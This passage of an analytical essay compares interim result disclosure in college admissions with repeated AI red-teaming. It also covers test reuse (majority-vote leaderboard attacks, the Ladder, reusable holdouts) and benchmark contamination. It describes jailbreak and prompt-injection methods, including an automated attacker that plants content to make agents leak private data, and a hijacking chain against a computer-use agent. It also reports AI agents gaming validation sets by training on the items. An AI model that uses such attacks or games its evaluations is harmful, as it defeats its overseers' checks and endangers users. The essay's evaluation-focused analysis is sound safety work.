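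Most applicants were at little risk to begin with, and the updates may have made their choices worse. As the deadline approached, they tended to rank safer programmes above riskier ones. This order can hurt an applicant who prefers the riskier programmes and cannot help her, because a safer programme may admit her before she is considered for one she prefers.

Kovač and colleagues reran the 2015 admissions with every list reordered from the most competitive programme to the least. About 24% of applicants got into a more competitive programme, while 9.6% lost their place because higher-scoring applicants now took it. These figures assume that everyone prefers more competitive programmes, which isn't true. In a 2019 survey, about 8% of applicants had true preferences that ran from the easiest programme to get into to the hardest.

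The same survey found that, before seeing any results, about 26% of applicants left out or moved down favourites that they thought were less likely to admit them. This caution was unnecessary because they could change their lists later. It also deprived them of information, since the system gives applicants results only for the programmes on their lists.

### Running out of time

Accurate results are of little use to applicants who have no time to act on them. In Inner Mongolia, applicants name one university at a time and can change it as often as they like until the deadline. *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* analyses the 2018 records of 27,196 applicants to top-tier universities. About 49% changed their application in the final hour, and 1,785 of them still ended up without a place. The records also include 1,486 applicants who got no place even though their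 scores met the final cutoff of a university they had applied to earlier and then dropped.

An example from the same paper shows how a deadline can cause this kind of harm even if everyone behaves sensibly. Four universities have one seat each, and all use the same exam score. The applicants are Ivo, Jana, Karl and Lea, from highest score to lowest.

| Applicant | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
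| Ivo | North | South |
| Jana | North | South |
| Karl | South | East |
| Lea | East | West |

In the first round, everyone except Jana gets a provisional place at their first choice. In the second, Jana applies to South and displaces Karl. If the process stops there, Karl has no place, although West is empty and his score would get him into East. With two more rounds, Karl would displace Lea at East, Lea would move to West, and everyone would have a place. The deadline hurts Karl but helps Lea, who keeps her first choice only because Karl has no time to apply there.

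When all universities use the same score and applicants keep choosing their favourite of the universities still open to them, the process needs at most as many rounds as there are applicants. Stopping sooner never reduces anyone's chance of getting their first choice, but it can leave more people without a place. With four applicants, random preferences and only two rounds, the lowest-scoring applicant has a 27% chance of getting her first choice, compared with 25% when there is no deadline. Her chance of getting no place rises from zero to 28.5%.

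A short deadline also gives applicants less reason to choose honestly. An applicant who expects to run out of rounds may do better by applying immediately to a university that nobody else will choose. She must then guess her chances again, which interim disclosure was supposed to make unnecessary.

Gong and Liang (2025), in *A Dynamic Matching Mechanism for College Admissions*, had reached a more favourable conclusion about this type of system. They proved that rational applicants will almost certainly reach a stable and efficient matching if they have enough chances to revise their choices. In a simple laboratory market, the system produced less stable outcomes than deferred acceptance and less efficient ones than the Boston mechanism, an older procedure in which every acceptance is immediately final. In a complicated market, it was as stable as deferred acceptance and as efficient as the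 Boston mechanism, because both of them performed worse there. These results support interim disclosure mainly where choices are hard, and only if people have time to use the information.

Field evidence is mixed too. *Time-constrained Dynamic Mechanisms for College Admissions* cites Kang, Ha, Chen and Deng's study of Inner Mongolia's switch from immediate acceptance to the current system. The switch reduced the number of applicants who lost a place they wanted to someone with a lower score. But the new system still did worse on this measure than the parallel mechanism, in which applicants don't revise their choices in response to provisional results.

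AI testing has a similar problem with deadlines. If a developer repairs a system after the last round, the evaluator's results describe a version the developer no longer plans to release.

### When accurate information lowers welfare

Accurate information can do harm even when everyone has time to use it and uses it well. New York City uses a lottery to break ties between school applicants, and since 2022 it has told families their lottery numbers before they apply. *The Double-Edged Sword of Information* (Naghizadeh and Wang, 2026) asked whether this makes students better off overall.

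Their main example has three students and three schools with one seat each. The lottery alone determines priority, and each student may apply to only one school. All students rank the schools in the same order, but some care more than others about getting the best one. Each student has an 80% chance of being selective and a 20% chance of being flexible. Students know their own type but not the others'.

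| Type of student | Value of school A | Value of school B | Value of school C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Flexible | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

A student with no place gets 0. If students know their lottery numbers, the one with the best number applies to A. The next knows that A is taken and applies to B, and the last applies to C, so everyone gets a place.

If the numbers are secret, selective students all apply to A, because nothing else is worth much to them. A flexible student would have a 41% chance of getting into A, so applying there is worth 0.41 × 0.65, or about 0.27. She has an 81% chance of getting into B, so applying there is worth 0.81 × 0.34, or about 0.28. That is slightly more, so she applies to B, and nobody applies to C.

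School A now fills unless all three students are flexible, so the probability that it fills is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.992. School B fills unless all three are selective, which gives 1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.488. On average, only about half the students get a place. Yet the total value of the places is higher than when everyone gets one:

| School | Average value, numbers secret | Average value, numbers revealed |
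|---|---|---|
| A | 0.992 × 0.97 = 0.962 | 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.906 |
| B | 0.488 × 0.34 = 0.166 | 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.084 |
| C | 0 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.128 | 1.000 |

When the numbers are secret, flexible students leave A to those who want it most, and selective students leave B to those who would value it. When the numbers are public, a flexible student with the best number takes A, even though a selective student would probably have valued it more. A selective student with the second-best number then takes B, which is worth almost nothing to her but might have been worth 0.34 to someone else. Each student makes the best use of what she knows, but publishing the numbers means the seats go to students who value them less.

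Whether this counts as harm depends on what the city wants. Revealing the numbers raised the share of students with a place from 49% to 100%, and a school authority might reasonably care more about that than about total value. The result also depends on students' lists being short. In Naghizadeh and Wang's simulations, revealing the numbers still made a visible difference when students could list 12 schools, but the difference tended to shrink as lists grew. It disappears if everyone ranks every school.

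Naghizadeh and Wang found that partial information is sometimes worse than either full information or none. In the example, however, telling students only whether they were among the first two or last gave a total value of 1.012, between the results for full information and none. The model assumes that students can work out how everyone else will respond, which many of Artemov and Pan's subjects could not do.

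Ho (2025), in *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty*, found that learning more about their own preferences can also hurt applicants. In Ho's model, programmes make offers, and applicants learn more about the programmes before deciding, as graduate students do on visit days. Better-informed applicants accept different offers, so programmes have to change how many offers they make to fill their places. An applicant may then choose more wisely but from fewer offers. In one of Ho's examples, better information leaves at least one applicant worse off and none better off.

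In both models, people compete for a fixed number of places, so one person's better choice can take a place from someone else. A safety test has no fixed number of passes, so telling one AI developer more about its system's failures doesn't make it harder for another to pass. Helping one developer is more likely to harm others if they compete for the top positions in a public ranking.

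## What developers learn from repeated rounds of red-teaming

Recent experiments mostly support the third premise, that developers in a red-teaming cycle learn from results as applicants do. Systems become harder to break after rounds of attack and repair, even with methods that developers didn't use in making the repairs. But the gains tend to be smaller against unfamiliar attacks and attackers who can change tactics, and a repair in one area may help little in another.

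### One cycle of attack and repair

In June 2026 the US government suspended Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for two weeks over a reported jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Anthropic (2026) investigated and found that other models, including several of its own older ones, could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive security work, but still trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour.

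The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested the new safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports Anthropic's statement that CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also admitted that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Testers usually save many attacks along with the system's responses. A person, another AI model or a short piece of code then decides which responses count as failures. Mistakes at this stage can lead a developer to fix something that wasn't broken. OpenAI found that its attacker models often exploited ambiguous cases, in which the grading code marked a reasonable response as a failure.

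Next, the developer groups the failures by cause. Ten successful attacks may all exploit the same weakness, and attacks that look alike may need different fixes. AI graders are less reliable at this step than at spotting failures. When Zhang and colleagues had AI models review one another's verdicts, the models mostly agreed on whether a response was a failure but gave less consistent reasons and risk scores.

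Which repair will work depends on why the safeguard failed. The UK AI Security Institute found settings in OpenAI's products that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed these by changing the product's configuration. Training the filters better would not have helped, because the content never reached them. When a filter receives harmful content but misclassifies it, further training is the obvious repair.

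After the repair, the developer tests the system again. Repeating the original attacks shows whether the repair stops them, but only new attacks can show whether it removed the underlying weakness. The developer also needs to check that the repair hasn't broken anything legitimate users need.

### Scores, lists of failures and diagnosed causes

A developer can use an attack success rate to compare two versions of a system and decide which to keep, but the rate doesn't explain the failures and can improve for the wrong reasons. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT‑5‑Mini to give some instructions priority over others, so that a user could not, for example, talk it into revealing a PIN that the operator had told it to keep secret. When they left out the training tasks that penalised unnecessary refusals, the model resisted slightly more attacks (95.7%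 instead of 94.1%). Its average helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a developer who knew only the attack success rate would have picked the less useful model.

Looking at several scores together can help developers decide how to fix a model. The ReSI procedure tries many training recipes, keeps the best, and revises recipes according to which score was disappointing. If a candidate model refuses too many harmless requests, the procedure adds harmless requests that resemble the attacks. If the candidate has become worse at following instructions, it adds more ordinary tasks or trains more gently. If safety has barely improved, it combines attacks from more sources. It makes these changes without establishing why any particular attack succeeded.

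A developer can train a system on a list of its failures without understanding the attacks behind them, but the system may learn to resist only those attacks. OpenAI warns that collections of attacks from people and from real use are small, so models quickly overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

Developers can use a diagnosis of why an attack worked to decide what to change. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI agent could use such diagnoses. One agent attacked a pharmacy management program that had ten known vulnerabilities, and another repaired it. After each successful attack, the attacker reported the file and code at fault and the root cause. Neither agent remembered anything from one round to the next, so progress carried over only through the repaired program.

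After five rounds, the program withstood attack and kept working in 90% of the test cases. Huang and colleagues compared this with a system in which the agents cooperated instead of competing. That system stopped attacks by breaking the program in as many as 60% of cases. The program never broke this way when the repairing agent had the attacker's reports. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the precise reports, which gave the repairing agent no reason to make indiscriminate changes.

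The cooperating system's results were also pooled over several rounds, so extra rounds alone are unlikely to explain the difference. But the two systems differed in ways other than their reports, and ten vulnerabilities in one program are a small sample. The 90% may also include vulnerabilities that the attacker never managed to exploit, because a test case counted as a success whenever the attack failed and the program still worked.

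These results fit the evidence from admissions, where definite information about an applicant's own position helped more than general statistics. But none of these experiments included the direct test, which would be to give one team a score and another a diagnosis of the same failures.

### Familiar attacks, new attacks and attackers who adapt

Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier system, MART, published in 2023, that alternated between attack and repair. One model wrote attacks, and another trained on safe answers to them. More recent work has tested repaired systems on a wider range of attacks.

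In ReSI, Zheng and colleagues repaired four models using requests from the WildJailbreak collection. They then tested the models on other requests set aside from that collection, and on X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack method they had kept out of training. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Rounds of repair accepted | WildJailbreak, before and after | X-Teaming, before and after |
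|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 11.05% → 0.45% | 80.50% → 16.98% |
| Ministral | 2 | 85.15% → 2.60% | 100% → 27.67% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 35.15% → 0.70% | 98.74% → 37.74% |
| Safin | 1 | 2.10% → 0.35% | 64.78% → 43.40% |

The repairs helped against both kinds of attack, so the models had learned more than the particular attacks they trained on. But after repair, the familiar kind of attack succeeded less than 3% of the time on every model, while X-Teaming still succeeded 17% to 43% of the time. Safin had looked fairly safe from the start if judged by WildJailbreak alone.

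The repairs also lowered Ministral's score on a set of difficult science questions from 71% to 66%. The procedure wasn't designed to catch this kind of decline, because it did not test the candidates' knowledge or reasoning.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment shows how much the choice of test matters. The defender wrote rules for a filter that blocks harmful requests and revised them after each of four rounds. The attacker also changed its methods, so each round's score came from attacks aimed at the current filter. The filter stopped none of the attacks at first and 45% by the final round, while the average number of turns the attacker needed for each success rose from 1.50 to 11.09. Later versions of the filter were also better at stopping attacks from earlier rounds.

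Huang and colleagues also tested the first and last versions of the filter on prompts from four public benchmarks. On one benchmark, the first version stopped 96% of the prompts and the last stopped 99%. A developer relying on that benchmark would have thought the first version nearly perfect, although it had stopped none of the attacks from an opponent that could adapt.

### Training the attacker as well

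An attacker that never improves will eventually stop finding new failures. OpenAI therefore trained its automated attacker, GPT‑Red, by self-play, in which attackers and defenders train against each other.

In each exercise, a defending model has an ordinary task, such as searching the web or dealing with emails, and the attacker may alter one piece of outside content that the defender will read. The attacker has a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. It can try several drafts and see how the defender responds before it submits one. An attack that breaks the rules earns nothing. Otherwise the attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing its task. Training then adjusts both the attacker and the defender.

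In a smaller OpenAI trial, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. Defenders trained this way resisted new attacks better than defenders trained against an attacker that did not learn, even when that attacker could revise its drafts. A defender therefore seems to learn more from failures found after its latest repair than from further failures against an attacker that stays the same.

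Self-play also led to overfitting. Attackers trained against only one defender tended to settle on a narrow class of attack, so OpenAI trained GPT‑Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. The final training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent main models.

OpenAI then included GPT‑Red's attacks in the training of GPT‑5.6 and tested the model in several ways:

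- It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT‑Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some datasets, and the whole field of agentic coding, out of this training. Across these tests, GPT‑5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- It let GPT‑Red attack the finished model in scenarios modelled on a public red-teaming competition, trying out drafts as it went. Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
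- It reran attacks that people had written for that competition. The model resisted all of them, once OpenAI had corrected one grading error.

The first result looks the weakest, but it comes partly from attacks chosen for their difficulty. The other two tests were easier than they may seem. Competition participants wrote their attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT‑5.6. GPT‑Red could adapt, but GPT‑5.6 had already trained on GPT‑Red's attacks. Neither test measures how the model would fare against a new opponent who could study it and try again.

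### People who are free to adapt

Guo and colleagues ran that kind of test on GPT‑5‑Mini. During training, an attacker model drafted an attack, received feedback on whether it worked against the current version of the system, and revised it. The final draft became a training example. The attacker itself was not trained, but its attacks became harder to resist because each one had to get past an improved system.

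Guo and colleagues then recruited 127 people across the United States, with qualifications ranging from high school diplomas to PhDs. Each person attacked ten combinations of a system and a type of task, and could keep refining their attacks. For every person assigned to a combination, the researchers added $30 to a prize split among those who broke it. The prize was usually $510, so people earned more when few others broke the same combination, and nobody gained by sharing a method.

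Some people attacked the original model and some attacked the trained one. Others attacked the trained model while a monitor, a second copy of the model, checked each response for violations.

| System | Tasks attempted | Average attempts per task | Tasks on which the attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 271 | 33 | 36.2% |
| Trained model | 265 | 52 | 11.7% |
| Trained model with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% |

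Attackers tried harder against the trained model but succeeded only about a third as often. This is better evidence of a lasting repair than a score on fixed attacks, because the attackers could respond to the repair. The monitor's benefit is less certain, because the percentages correspond to about 31 successes without it and 19 with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

However, the people chose from the same 19 types of task that Guo and colleagues had used in training, so they were making new attacks on familiar rules. Less familiar tasks had only fixed tests, and the results varied. When the trained model had a written safety policy to follow, it behaved unsafely 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the original. But it was no better than the original at handling conflicts between the instructions of the company that provides the model and those of the developer who builds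 on it.

The training also made the model slightly less pleasant to use. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on realistic questions fell from 71% to 66%, but its science and mathematics scores did not fall.

The monitor shows how a fixed test can mislead a developer about which repair to choose. Against fixed attacks, adding safeguards like the monitor to the trained model improved resistance only slightly, in some cases reduced it, and made the model somewhat less capable. But when Guo and colleagues trained an automated attacker to beat the model, the monitor greatly slowed the attacker's progress. Without adaptive tests, they might have discarded a useful safeguard. The attacker's success rate still kept climbing the longer it trained, so the monitor's protection was limited.

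### Repairs prompted by outside evaluators

The clearest documented case of an outside report leading to a specific repair involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. In July 2025, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in it. They first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found that combining the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could let an attacker control the computers it was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

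This is OpenAI's account, but NIST, the US standards agency, also credits CAISI's evaluations with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic. A list of separate failures may not be enough, because in this case each flaw looked harmless until the testers worked out how the flaws fitted together.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI on biological misuse offers evidence from several rounds. OpenAI used the same set of universal jailbreaks from the institute to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement, so the result shows little about how the monitoring handles new attacks. The institute's own judgement is more informative because its testers could keep changing their methods. It found the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have led OpenAI to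 ban an ordinary user's account. The testers could work around these obstacles because OpenAI had turned off account bans for them and let them read its monitors' reasoning.

Developers may also release a fix before anyone has fully retested it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

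OpenAI says its policy for GPT‑5.6 is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, mitigate it and test again. It also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. The UK institute still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI mitigated the specific attacks reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

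OpenAI may still have learned something between rounds. Experts with good access may be able to break almost any current system, in which case a pass-or-fail result would be the same every time, however much the system improved. The time they need is a better measure. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute's testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

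The strength of safeguards also varies between developers. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Breaking the safeguards of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model, while those of GPT‑5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the tests. The latter two models come from the developers whose repairs are described above. This is consistent with repeated testing working, but it could also reflect how much each developer spends on safeguards in general.

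A model's safeguards may be stronger against some kinds of harmful request than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a red-teamer says it took about five hours to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, a narrow category in which companies have invested heavily. Breaking the same model's safeguards against other kinds of harmful request took about ten minutes.

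## Why a test loses value each time its results are revealed

The fourth premise is that a test stays informative after the evaluator reveals its results. Admissions systems don't need this premise, because the final cutoff is the admission rule, and an applicant who meets it has succeeded. An evaluator who puts 1,000 harmful requests to an AI system is using them as a sample, and cares much more about all the other requests that users might make. A developer can therefore reach the pass mark without making the system respond safely to those other requests.

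The exam used in admissions would be much less useful if applicants saw the questions beforehand. But admissions cutoffs come out too late to help anyone prepare for the exam, whereas an AI developer gets results before the next test.

### What 1,000 items can measure

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, drawn at random from the cases that matter. A system's true score is the share of all such cases it would get right. By Hoeffding's inequality, a score on n items differs from the true score by more than ε with probability at most 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. For one system and 1,000 items, the test score is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the true score with 95% confidence.

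With 400 systems there are 400 chances of an unlucky gap, so the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 400 times as large. Setting it to 5% gives

400 × 2e<sup>−2,000ε²</sup> = 0.05, so ε = √(ln 16,000 / 2,000) ≈ 0.07.

All 400 scores lie within about 7 points of their true values, with 95% confidence. Testing 400 systems instead of one adds less than 3 points to the possible error. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that this calculation is valid only if nobody used the test's results to choose the systems.

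They also describe an attack that shows what can happen otherwise. In a slightly stronger version, someone submits 400 lists of random answers and learns each list's exact score. She reverses every answer on any list that scored below half, so a list with 49% right becomes 51% right. Then she answers each item by a majority vote of the 400 lists.

A random list gets 500 items right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8. Its average distance from 500, in either direction, is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 12.6 items. After the reversals, the lists average 51.26% of items right.

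On average, about 205 of the 400 lists will then have the right answer to an item. That number varies from item to item with a standard deviation of √(400 × ½ × ½) = 10, so the 200 votes needed for a majority are about half a standard deviation below the average. If the number is normally distributed, it exceeds 200 on about 69% of items, which is the majority vote's score on the test. On new items it scores 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about them.

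This is consistent with the earlier calculation. Each of the 400 lists existed before the attacker saw any results, and each probably scored within 7 points of its true score of 50%. She built the majority vote, a 401st entry, from the results, and its score is 19 points too high.

| Number of exact scores revealed | Possible error if all entries are fixed in advance | Majority vote's score on the test | Majority vote's score on new items |
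|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 7.0 points | 69% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 7.4 points | 84% | 50% |

In Blum and Hardt's original version, the attacker discards the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. With 400 lists, she would reach about 64%.

Instead of submitting random answers, a serious developer might try 400 small changes to a system, keep the ones that raised its score, and combine them. If some of those changes raised the score only by luck, the combined system will look better than it is, for the same reason as the majority vote.

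### Giving shorter answers

An evaluator can limit the damage by revealing less each time. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a system, one after another, and learns only whether each one passed. There are 2<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of results, or about a million, and each would lead the developer to one particular final system. Someone who knew the developer's methods could therefore list every possible final system before the test began.

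Because that list doesn't depend on the results, the earlier formula applies, with 2<sup>20</sup> systems instead of 400:

ε = √(ln(2 × 2<sup>20</sup> / 0.05) / 2,000) ≈ 0.094.

With 95% confidence, the final system's score is within about 9 points of its true value, no matter how the developer used the answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives the general version of this result.

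If the evaluator had revealed 20 exact scores, each with 1,001 possible values, the same formula would give a maximum error of 27 points. Most developers would stay well below these maximums, but 9 points is a large margin for a safety test, and halving it would take four times as many items.

Developers may not always need exact scores. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents build machine-learning models for eight tasks, including classifying images and modelling language. Some agents saw a full numerical score for each model they tried. Others learned only whether each model beat their previous best, and their models did at least as well on held-out data in all eight tasks. But the agents could also learn a lot from their own training data. A developer with a broken safeguard may have no comparable source of information about what went wrong.

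### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure that keeps answering questions as long as the developer isn't overfitting. The developer has one set of items to study freely. The evaluator keeps a second set from the same source, called the holdout, and the developer can consult it only as follows:

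1. The developer submits a system, and the procedure scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, the procedure reports the score on the developer's own set. The developer learns only that the holdout roughly agrees.
3. If the scores are far apart, the procedure reports the holdout score with a small random error added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the procedure stops answering.

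The procedure also makes small random changes to how close the scores must be. This technique comes from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing any individual in the data. Here it limits how much any single test item can influence the answers, so the developer can't gradually work out what the holdout contains.

Dwork and colleagues proved that every answer is likely to be close to the true score until the budget runs out, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. A developer whose improvements are real uses almost none of the budget.

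They tested the procedure on 10,000 training items and 10,000 holdout items, with labels assigned at random so that no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. An analyst picked the 500 variables that seemed to predict the labels best, checked them against the holdout and combined them into a model. With an ordinary holdout, the model appeared more than 63% accurate. With the new procedure, the estimate was accurate to within the 4 percentage points its settings allowed. When some of the variables really predicted the labels, the analyst could still find a good model.

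The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires. Under the proof's formula, keeping the error below 7 points over 400 questions would take about 3 million holdout items, even with a budget of one. Red-teamers rarely have close to that many. They would also need to give the developer a second set of attacks from the same source, and the developer would never learn from the procedure why an attack had worked.

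### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's procedure, the Ladder, is for competitions that publish each participant's best score so far. It publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 70%. If the next submission scores 71%, the published score stays at 70%. If it instead scores 72.6%, the Ladder rounds this to the nearest multiple of the margin and publishes 72%.

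Scores can't exceed 100%, so a 2-point margin allows only about 50 announcements, however many submissions there are. The majority-vote attack gains little because each new record makes the next one harder to set by luck. Blum and Hardt tried an attack adapted to the Ladder on a 4,000-item test, using a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The published score rose no further than chance would explain. The attack produced a large false improvement under the rules that the competition platform Kaggle used at the time, which revealed scores to five decimal places.

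Limiting what the leaderboard revealed affected honest competitors very little. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore the 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the ranking was almost the same as the original.

The Ladder's error provably grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas the error in the majority-vote attack on exact scores grows with the square root. But the guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 400 submissions, it allows an error of roughly 35 points even with the best choice of margin.

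Bertran and colleagues obtained a tighter guarantee by announcing only that a submission had set a record, not its score, and by fixing the number of submissions and records in advance. With 5,000 items, 50 submissions and at most seven records, the last record-holder's score is within 4.7 points of its true value. In their experiments, the scores agents were optimising never differed from the held-out scores by more than 1.9 points.

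Participants can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account gets its own series of announcements. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed to keep the error small grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

A more serious problem for AI testing is that evaluators usually report several scores. A safety evaluator might give separate results for biological misuse, cyber misuse and needless refusals. Allouah and Duchi (2026) showed in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that reporting several scores weakens the Ladder's protection. Few submissions set a record on a single overall score, but many more can be the best under some weighting of several criteria, so the evaluator has to make more announcements. The number of test items needed can grow exponentially with the number of criteria,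 up to the number needed to answer every question accurately.

Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks or categories. They submitted thousands of systems that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then used the results to combine the more successful systems. In one version of the attack, they saw an overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, they saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task.

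Allouah and Duchi counted how often the combined system ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials with overall scores and 95% with task-by-task scores. On the HELM Lite benchmark, the figures were 0.8% and 99%. The combined system never ranked first on the held-out items. These were deliberate attacks, and the researchers did not determine how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

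For a developer making repairs, the Ladder also withholds too much, because it never explains what went wrong.

### How much harm reuse has done

The older evidence from real tests was reassuring. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle divides each test in two. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the competition, and their scores on the other part decide the winner. Scores on the second part were generally not much lower than on the first, as they would have been if competitors had overfitted to the part they could see.

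Even among the best submissions, accuracy on the visible and hidden parts of the test typically differed by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had obvious causes. In one competition the visible part had only 90 items, in another the data came from seven people, and in a third the organisers hadn't divided the items at random.

Also in 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Accuracy was 11 to 14% lower on the new images, but the models ranked in much the same order. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), the usual interpretation is that most of the drop came from differences between the old and new images, not from overfitting.

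Blum and Hardt had suggested one reason reuse might do so little harm. If researchers respond only to clear improvements on the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rules voluntarily.

Fregonara and colleagues measured the harm by training 36,000 small and medium-sized models. For each of 40 combinations of model design and task, they repeatedly tried 30 settings and picked the one that scored best on either a separate validation set or the test itself. Picking on the test raised average scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points. Only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places when every design had this advantage, but when only one design had it, that design overtook a rival in 18 of the 40 cases.

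These findings are less reassuring for safety tests than for rankings. If reuse adds 2 points to every model's score, the best model still comes first. But a developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to release needs to know how often it fails, and with those 2 extra points, a system that fails 3% of the time could appear to fail only 1% of the time. Fregonara and colleagues also chose their 30 settings at random, without using earlier results to pick the next one. A developer who learns from each round could overfit more.

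### When more is at stake

Competitors in the Kaggle studies had little to gain from inflating the visible score, because the hidden one decided the winner. AI companies, however, can gain customers from a high public ranking. In Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test many models privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4.

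Choosing the best of 27 scores raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. On the 1,000-item test, 27 systems with true scores of 50% would produce a top score of about 53% on average. In practice the variants may differ in quality, so part of the gain can be real, but the public can't tell how much if it sees only the top score.

Companies whose models appeared more often also received more of the users' questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third combined. To test the data's value, they trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

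Some of this improvement may reflect better answers to the kinds of questions Arena users ask, but Singh and colleagues concluded that the Arena's policies led to overfitting to the Arena itself. The paper acknowledges that several of them worked for Cohere, which had submitted its own models and felt at a disadvantage. The paper recommends that the organisers publish every score and limit how many variants a company can test privately.

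### When developers can see the items

Scores reveal a test's contents slowly, but a developer who has the items can train on them directly. SWE-bench Verified contained 500 programming problems from public software projects, and for more than a year it was a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark. The research group Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

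OpenAI had used another model to question its own GPT‑5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the problems. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the wording. The problems and their solutions were public, so they had probably entered the training data without anyone intending to cheat.

The benchmark also had faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. Some automatic checks rejected correct solutions for not using a name that the problem description never mentioned. A model that remembered the original solution could still supply the name. In one such case, GPT‑5.2's written reasoning showed that it knew about the required detail from the software's release notes. The faults therefore increased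 the advantage of remembering solutions, and higher scores increasingly measured exposure to the benchmark instead of programming skill.

Bertran and colleagues deliberately produced a similar problem. They let their AI agents see the validation items and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. The agents often trained on the items. At 38 of the 102 points checked, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result. The researchers had also made some of the tasks easier to overfit, so seeing the items may not explain the whole gap.

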